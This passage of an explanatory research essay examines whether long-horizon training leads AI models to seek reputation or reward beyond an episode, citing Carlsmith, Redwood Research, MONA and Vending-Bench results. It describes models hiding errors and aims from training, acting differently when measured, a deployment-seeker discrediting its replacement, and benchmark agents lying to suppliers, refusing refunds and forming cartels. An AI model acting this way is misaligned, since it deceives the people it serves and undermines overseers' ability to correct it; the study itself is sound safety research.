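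Later evidence supports their main warning more than their finding about targeting. Thumbs ratings from real users can contribute to flattery in a deployed product, as happened with GPT-4o, but that model flattered people widely instead of singling out a few. In the trials by Ibrahim and colleagues, sycophancy did not affect people with weak social ties or agreeable personalities more than others. The most serious harm may still fall on a small group. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, a group far too small to affect an average satisfaction score.

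### What each measure does to the founder's adviser

The table shows how an adviser that warns about the cancellations in month 1 would score on four measures, and how a less honest adviser could score well on each.

| Measure | Effect on the month-1 warning | How to score well without good advice |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the meeting | Penalises it, because the founder is annoyed | Praise the plan |
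| Satisfaction a year later | Rewards it if the founder has seen the losses and remembers who predicted them | Flatter on matters the accounts never settle, and blame losses on the market |
| Return over a year | Rewards it only if saving companies keeps more founders than annoyance drives away | Make the founder feel unable to decide anything alone |
| Welfare after a year | Rewards it if the founder acts on it and the company improves | Steer the founder towards whatever the measure counts |

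After the rollback, OpenAI promised to emphasise later satisfaction, but surveys of it can miss users who have left. Suppose that 100 founders hear praise and 100 hear the warning. After a year, 40 of the praised founders have gone out of business and don't answer the survey, while the other 60 give an average of 4.5 out of 5. Of the warned founders, 20 have left in annoyance and the other 80 give an average of 4. Praise appears to produce more satisfaction. But if the founders who went out of business would have given 1 and those who left in annoyance 2, the averages for all the founders are 3.1 with praise and 3.6 with the warning. A developer has to contact the people who left, because a survey inside the product cannot reach them.

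Later welfare is the hardest of these measures to improve with words alone, and the hardest to collect. If the warning raised a company's chance of surviving the year from 50% to 60%, a developer would need about 385 founders in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and would have to wait the full year. A thumbs-up arrives in seconds. Even good advice may produce no visible gain. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. According to the study's title, this did not improve their well-being.

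The developer must also decide what counts as the founder's welfare. The best advice may be to close the company now if welfare means personal savings, or to put the family savings into the company if welfare means the company's survival.

In month 10, the adviser discovers its own error in the month-4 market estimate, and the measures again differ. Admitting the error would probably lower the founder's rating that day and might also lower later satisfaction and return, since nobody else was likely to find it. A welfare measure would reward the admission if the founder could still change a decision that depended on the estimate. If it was too late for that, none of the four measures would give the adviser a reason to mention the error.

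## Whether training on long tasks gives models longer-term aims

Developers also have a reason unrelated to flattery to lengthen the feedback horizon. They want agents that can finish jobs lasting hours or weeks, so they use long-horizon agentic training, which is reinforcement learning on many-step tasks where reward depends on the result of the whole task. Suppose a developer gives the founder's adviser a single score for all three years of its work. The adviser then has to learn how advice in month 1 affects the accounts in month 20. It might also develop aims that extend to month 40, after the scored period has ended.

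### What a long episode rewards

Carlsmith considers a model whose episodes last a calendar month. Each update depends on what the model's actions led to over the following month, so training penalises the model for ignoring consequences within that month but not for ignoring later ones. Carlsmith's extreme example is the state of distant galaxies in the year five trillion, which cannot affect any update. If the model ever gave up reward within the month for the sake of those galaxies, training would work against its concern for them, unless the model hid the concern to protect it from training. The same argument applies to episodes of five minutes and of a year.

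A longer episode postpones the date after which discovery of an error can no longer lower the adviser's score. Suppose the score is the founder's opinion of the adviser at the end of the episode, and an error it made in month 4 will come to light in month 20. A 12-month episode rewards silence about the error, while a 36-month episode penalises silence. If the error will come to light in month 40, both episodes reward silence.

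Longer episodes also give an on-episode reward-seeker time for more ambitious misconduct. Carlsmith points out that in a month-long episode, such a model would have a reason to support an attempt to seize control of the reward process if the attempt could bring it reward before the episode ended. Few such attempts could do that within five minutes.

Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that long episodes make beyond-episode aims somewhat more likely. His most concrete reason is that pursuing a distant goal takes habits of attention, rules of thumb and good predictions about the future, which long episodes would teach. More speculatively, such training might make the model think more often about things beyond the episode, and its goals could then attach to those things. He also has a "very hazy" intuition that a model used to caring about a whole year might drop the time limit altogether. He doesn't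 know how to justify this, and doubts that simplicity explains it, because "five minutes" is not clearly a simpler limit than "a month".

No experiment backs these arguments about what training might do. The point about habits and predictions matters most for an approval-seeker. In Byrnes's account, an agent with an approval drive responds to how good a plan feels now, so the adviser gives its warning only if it can imagine a grateful founder vividly enough. Training on long tasks could make the imagined future more detailed. The same drive might then produce reputation management instead of flattery, without any change in the agent's aims.

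### Short training for long-term goals

A developer that uses real year-long episodes to train an agent to maximise a company's profit can run many copies at once to collect more data, but it still has to wait a year to see whether each correction worked. Carlsmith suggests that developers may instead build agents out of trained models without training them directly on the long-term result. Developers could also reward short-term behaviour according to how well they expect it to turn out.

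Suppose an experienced investor reads the adviser's month-1 advice and rates how likely it is to make the company profitable in three years. The adviser receives its reward the same day. It may learn to care about profit in year three, or it may learn to impress the investor. Carlsmith argues that if the investor judges well and is hard to manipulate, an adviser that works for profit could score just as well or better, since it spends no effort thinking about the investor.

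If this succeeds, the developer has deliberately created a beyond-episode goal. Goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal other than the one its training specified, is usually a failure, but Carlsmith compares this case to an intentional form of it. The length of the episode no longer limits how far ahead the model's aims extend. That depends mainly on how far ahead the investor forecasts.

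Carlsmith worries that forecasts are noisier than results. The investor might correctly expect the company to succeed but fail to see that its success will harm other people. A reward based on what actually happened could account for that harm. Several long-term goals could therefore earn the same rating. For example, a developer might want to instil a goal restrained by honesty and be unable to tell whether it had done so.

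One of those goals could be the founder's lasting admiration. An adviser that wants the company to make money and one that wants the founder's thanks in year three both warn about the cancellations in month one, so the investor gives them the same rating. Of the methods here, this one seems the most likely to create a long-horizon reputation manager by accident.

### Learners that change their own future inputs

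This all assumes developers know where an episode ends. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger and colleagues examined learners whose actions change the inputs they receive later. A recommendation system can change its audience by driving some users away. Similarly, an adviser could raise its average rating by annoying its most demanding founders until they leave.

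Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and otherwise it is hidden. A myopic training algorithm can hide the incentive to drive founders away without removing it. It is hard to confirm that an incentive is hidden, because a learner that is too weak or has trained too little may ignore a revealed one. The researchers therefore built extremely simple environments, called unit tests, where they could be confident that a learner would act on any revealed incentive.

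Their results included the Q-learning agents mentioned earlier that gave points away to the next day's agent, even though their algorithm ignores later episodes. They also found that a form of population-based training, which trains many agents and selects among them, favoured giving the points away. Carlsmith explains the effect with a simplified example in which developers train 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each, then keep the agent that does best in the last game. That final choice rewards an agent for losing game 10 to improve at game 100, even if the updates during training never do.

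Developers make a similar choice whenever they compare versions of a model. When OpenAI used daily return rates to choose among versions of GPT-4o, it selected for what users did after each conversation ended. If companies keep or retire models based on a year of public opinion, they select for models that stay popular for a year, even if every training episode lasts an hour. But this is a weak influence compared with training, because choosing one of eight versions provides no more information than three yes-or-no answers.

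The 2020 experiments used very simple agents, so they are useful today mainly as a warning that an algorithm can reward behaviour across a boundary its designers thought would prevent this. They cannot show how often this happens when training language models.

### How many copies a reward-seeker cares about

If a model learns to seek reward, training may narrow its concern to reward in the current episode, or leave it also caring about reward in other episodes and for its other copies. It may be more likely to start by wanting reward for every copy, because people usually write about an AI model as a single thing with one name, and developers often train all its copies to share a personality.

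There is weak experimental support for this. Researchers deliberately produced a model that exploited flaws in its reward, then asked it to write instructions for a classifier that would detect such exploits. The model reasoned about how to weaken the classifier subtly, even though the classifier would not affect its current score. But a model built to misbehave is a poor guide to what ordinary training produces.

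Reinforcement learning can discourage a model from caring about other episodes when episodes affect each other. Suppose one episode rewards the adviser for a forecast, and another rewards it for confessing any shortcuts it took. An adviser that cares about other episodes may keep quiet so that developers don't block the shortcut, but it then loses the reward for confessing. Similarly, when several copies write a program together, a copy loses reward if it neglects its own part to help another. Training could narrow the model's concern to the current episode, or teach it to hide its wider concern until training ends. If episodes never affect each other, which still seems to be the usual arrangement, the model can keep its wider concern without hiding it.

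Narrowing the model's concern to its own reward may be the easier change, because both motives aim at reward and differ only in whose reward counts. A model that wants reward for other copies can also help one at almost any time, and each attempt gives training a chance to correct it. A model that wanted paperclips would find nothing in training worth taking a risk for, so training would have fewer such chances.

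Tests before release favour a model that hides its concern for outcomes beyond the current episode, since a model that seeks reward only within the episode has no stake in what happens after the test. Such concern could also spread after release, for example through notes that one copy of a model leaves for the next.

Two researchers who weighed these pressures in 2026 gave tentative, personal estimates of what a near-future model would be like if it sought reward. They put a 55% chance on an on-episode reward-seeker, 25% on a beyond-episode reward-seeker that hides its aim from training, and 20% on a beyond-episode reward-seeker that doesn't hide it. They favoured the first mainly because they expect near-future models to be bad at hiding their aims and to have an easily changed sense of self.

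### Wanting deployment and wanting esteem

A model might also want developers to choose it for release, whatever reward it gets. In *Fitness-Seekers*, Redwood Research groups this motive with reward-seeking. It defines a fitness-seeker as an AI that aims to influence how the released AI behaves, or aims at something that leads closely to that influence, such as reward. Redwood calls a fitness-seeker that wants to do the work after release, even if it gets less reward, a "deployment influence seeker".

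*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains how motives like this could survive training. Selection favours a motive if acting on it correlates with being selected. If developers mostly release the models they speak well of, a model that tries to make developers speak well of it will usually improve its chances of release. A desire for esteem and a desire for deployment could therefore survive for the same reason and would look much the same in most tests.

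Wanting esteem and wanting deployment can lead to different behavior when developers admire a model but don't intend to use it. Suppose developers plan to replace a well-liked adviser with a cheaper one. An adviser that wants esteem could accept this, especially if the announcement praises its work, while an adviser that wants deployment has a reason to make the replacement look unreliable. If founders come to dislike the adviser but their contracts bind them for ten years, only the adviser that wants esteem has a reason to regain their good opinion.

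Redwood Research also describes an AI whose behavior is close to managing its reputation with its developers. Above all, it wants everything to look good to them and wants them never to notice anything that would make them change the AI. Redwood calls this a "highly natural motivation" and expects it to occur alongside other drives that make the AI useful.

One proposed way to find reward-seekers is an "honest test". Developers truthfully offer a model control of its own weights and training process inside an isolated container, then see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An on-episode reward-seeker should accept, even if it knows the developers will then decide not to release it. A deployment influence seeker should refuse so that it can still be released. A model that wanted the developers' lasting esteem should also refuse, as should an honest model. A reward-seeker might also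 refuse because it thinks the offer is a trick.

Redwood Research warns that developers who keep retraining models until they pass such tests could select for aims that are harder to see, including a wish to stay in use. This would make a model care about its standing over a longer period even without long training episodes, because the pressure would come from repeated inspection.

The analysis gives another reason to expect time horizons to grow. A deployment influence seeker that is already in use may have little influence left to gain in the short term, so a small concern for later influence could start to determine its behavior. Similarly, an adviser that wants approval and already has the founder's complete trust can gain little more this month, so protecting next year's trust might matter more to it.

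### Foresight from an overseer

A developer may want an agent that takes sensible long-term steps without rewarding it for long schemes. In *MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, Farquhar and colleagues propose a method for this. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to all the reward that follows it in the episode, whereas MONA uses only the action's immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action improved future prospects.

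Suppose the adviser talks the founder out of hiring an accountant. This slightly annoys the founder, which lowers the adviser's immediate rating by 0.2 units, but the adviser's errors then go unnoticed, which raises its later ratings by a total of 2 units. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the step with 1.8 units, so the adviser learns to repeat it. Under MONA, the later ratings don't count towards this step. If the overseer thinks the advice made the founder's prospects worse by 1 unit, the step scores −1.2. The overseer doesn't need to realise that the adviser was hiding errors, only to judge that doing without an accountant is bad for the founder.

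Farquhar and colleagues compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. In the second, a model assessed loan applications in two steps, and ordinary training taught it to covertly pass sensitive information about the applicant from one step to the next. In the third, an agent in a simple grid was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in more boxes.

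MONA prevented the multi-step exploit in each setting without anyone having to detect it and without using information that ordinary training lacked. This is good evidence that removing the reward for a long plan can stop a model from learning it. However, the tasks with language models had only two steps, so they cannot show how much useful ability a model would lose under MONA in a three-year job, where an overseer may not recognise the value of an excellent but unfamiliar plan.

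MONA also leaves single-step exploits possible. If the adviser can persuade the overseer that accountants are a waste of money, the step might score +0.5 instead of −1.2. Farquhar and colleagues accept this tradeoff because single-step exploits are easier to deal with. MONA removes an approval-seeker's reward for building a reputation over years but makes the overseer's immediate approval more important, so it could lead the model to flatter the overseer in individual turns.

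Redwood Research considers what a reward-seeking model might learn to want under this method. In standard reinforcement learning, training strengthens an action at time *t* according to its return:

return = r(t) + γ × r(t+1) + γ² × r(t+2) + …

Here *r* is the reward at each step and γ is the discount factor. Language models often receive a single undiscounted reward at the end of the episode. Every action then has the same return, so a model that cares only about the return on its current action behaves like one that cares about the whole episode. MONA gives each action a different score, which favours caring only about the current action. Redwood Research thinks a model with that aim might be safer, since a takeover would be hard to carry out in a single action, but doubts that the model's separate actions would be unable to collude. It adds that MONA could just as well produce a mixture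 of other drives.

### What longer tasks do to ability

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, isolated the effect of task length by building tasks that had the same decision rules and required the same reasoning, and differed only in the number of actions needed to finish. Greater length alone made training severely unstable, which the researchers attribute to difficulties with exploration and credit assignment.

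Models are harder to train on longer tasks. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a 10-step task in 60% of attempts, but a 100-step task in 0.6%. Almost every attempt at the longer task gets no reward, so training has few successes to learn from. When an attempt does succeed, a single reward applies to all 100 actions, even if some were useless or harmful.

Kim and colleagues found that shortening the horizon during training made training stable and improved performance on long tasks. Models trained this way were also better at versions of a task longer than any they had practised. So if a model works competently for a week, we can't infer that its training rewarded it for consequences a week later. It may have learned on much shorter tasks and extended the skill.

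The study measured the models' ability and did not examine their aims. It also measured horizons in actions rather than days. A coding task with 500 actions may take an hour, while monthly consultations with the founder over three years might need only a few hundred messages. Practice on the coding task could teach a model to keep track of a plan without teaching it anything about waiting for the benefits of a reputation.

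### A simulated year with a vending machine

A simulation can fit a long period of business into a single run. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the AI agent evaluation company Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and restocks the machine, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and unhappy customers may ask for refunds at any time. The model is told in its instructions that its evaluation will depend "solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year.

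In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* reported six solo runs for each of three new models and compared their conduct with that of earlier models. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had deliberately invented the number. The table also draws on TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* for Opus 5's conduct.

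| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival bids, ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, proposed or joined price cartels in all six competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
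| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion about 30 times |

The most profitable model never lied, so success did not require dishonesty. Other models sometimes profited from lying. On day 6 of one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched that price. On day 200 of another run, it multiplied its real prices by about 0.79 and presented the results as a previous distributor's prices. It also said it had bought from that distributor for months, when it had been about three weeks.

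Lies like these would tempt a reputation manager, because a supplier cannot easily check what a competitor charges. But Opus 5.5 also misled suppliers about terms those suppliers had agreed to and could presumably look up. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments, which shows that it intended the deception to continue. None of this is good evidence that the models cared what suppliers thought of them, since bluffing about competing offers is a familiar tactic that they could have learned from human writing.

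Refunds could be a better test of long-term planning. Suppose a $3 refund keeps a customer who would otherwise leave, and that customer brings in $1 of profit a week. A refund on day 30 is worth about $48 in profit by the end of the year, but one on day 350 is worth only about $2. A model that plans for the final balance should pay refunds until about the last three weeks and then refuse them, while a model that values honest dealing should keep paying them to the end.

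This prediction holds only if customers remember how the business treated them. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, the season, the weather and price among the things that affect sales, but doesn't mention reviews or past refunds. If refusing a refund has no effect on sales, the way to get the highest balance is to refuse from the first day. Refusing most refunds, as Grok 4.7 did, could then be a sound response to the simulation and little evidence of how the model would treat customers who might come back.

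Conduct has also varied between Claude models without a steady trend. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed cartels and lied about paying refunds, while Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that deceptive negotiation then returned. Fable 5 planned to make a competitor a dependent customer in order to control that competitor's prices, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. Opus 5 colluded in every competitive game, and Opus 5.5 in none. If longer training tasks were the main cause of ruthless behaviour, we might expect it to increase more steadily as agents took on longer jobs. Developers' other training choices probably matter at least as much.

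The newest run is harder to interpret because the model recognised the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on a post by Andon Labs, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the paper behind the benchmark, including its model of demand for each product. Claude took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It placed only small orders, bargained weakly and finished 12th. Since it thought the complaints were part of a test, the only reputation it had to protect was its standing with the examiner.

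All of these runs are tests, not training, so they can't show that long tasks gave the models new aims. The models also got their aim from the instructions, which stated that only the bank balance counted.

### Task success and the pursuit of approval

Training on long tasks usually rewards success, such as a program that passes its tests or a business that makes money. This could reduce flattery, because telling a user that a broken program is excellent doesn't make it pass. It could also teach a model to plan far ahead without giving it a reason to want people's good opinion. If a model were trained to run a vending business whose customers remembered refusals, it would learn to protect its reputation, but only as a means to profit, much as Sobel's enemy builds trust to use it.

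The reward depends on approval again when developers cannot measure success directly. Suppose a developer scores the adviser after three years by how much cash the company has. The error in month 4 then affects the score only through the decisions it influenced. If a reviewer instead reads the adviser's final report and scores how competent the adviser seems, leaving out the error raises the score. Both episodes last three years, but only the second rewards the adviser for managing how it looks to the reviewer. Feedback given after the consequences are known would help only if the reviewer also learned about the error.

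Long-task training might also change whose approval a model seeks. In the tests of OpenAI's o3 described earlier, successive versions increasingly sided with the grader. A model like that might stop flattering the founder and instead produce whatever the grader seems to like. But it might aim for nothing beyond the score, so this change wouldn't necessarily give it longer-term aims.

A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that Claude Fable 5.2 cheats less when it thinks its behaviour is being measured. peralice gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, then added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the findings as very tentative.

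An on-episode reward-seeker could react this way if it took the line as a hint that honest behaviour would score better in this task. A model protecting its standing with its developers, or its chances of staying in use, could react the same way. Researchers could separate these explanations by stating the scoring rule in both versions and changing only whether the developers will see the result later.

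Developers normally train the same model on both people's ratings and long tasks. The ratings could make it tend to seek approval, and the long tasks could give it the foresight to do so over years. This combination seems more likely to produce a reputation manager than long tasks alone, but none of the experiments above tests it.

Researchers could test whether long tasks give models longer-term aims by training four copies of the same model, two on tasks of about 10 steps and two on tasks of about 200. In each pair, one copy's reward would depend on an automatic check of the result, and the other's on a simulated client's opinion at the end of the task. The researchers would then give all four copies the two-forecast test described earlier, to see whether any is accurate only about the figure a returning client will check.

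If long tasks alone make a model pursue approval over a longer term, both copies trained on 200-step tasks should do this. If the model also needs a reward for approval, only the copy trained on long tasks and rewarded for the client's opinion should do it. The researchers would also have to repeat the test after instructing all four copies to protect their reputations. If the copies trained on short tasks can't pursue long-term approval even when told to, their failure to do it unprompted could reflect a lack of skill and would not show that they had shorter-term aims.
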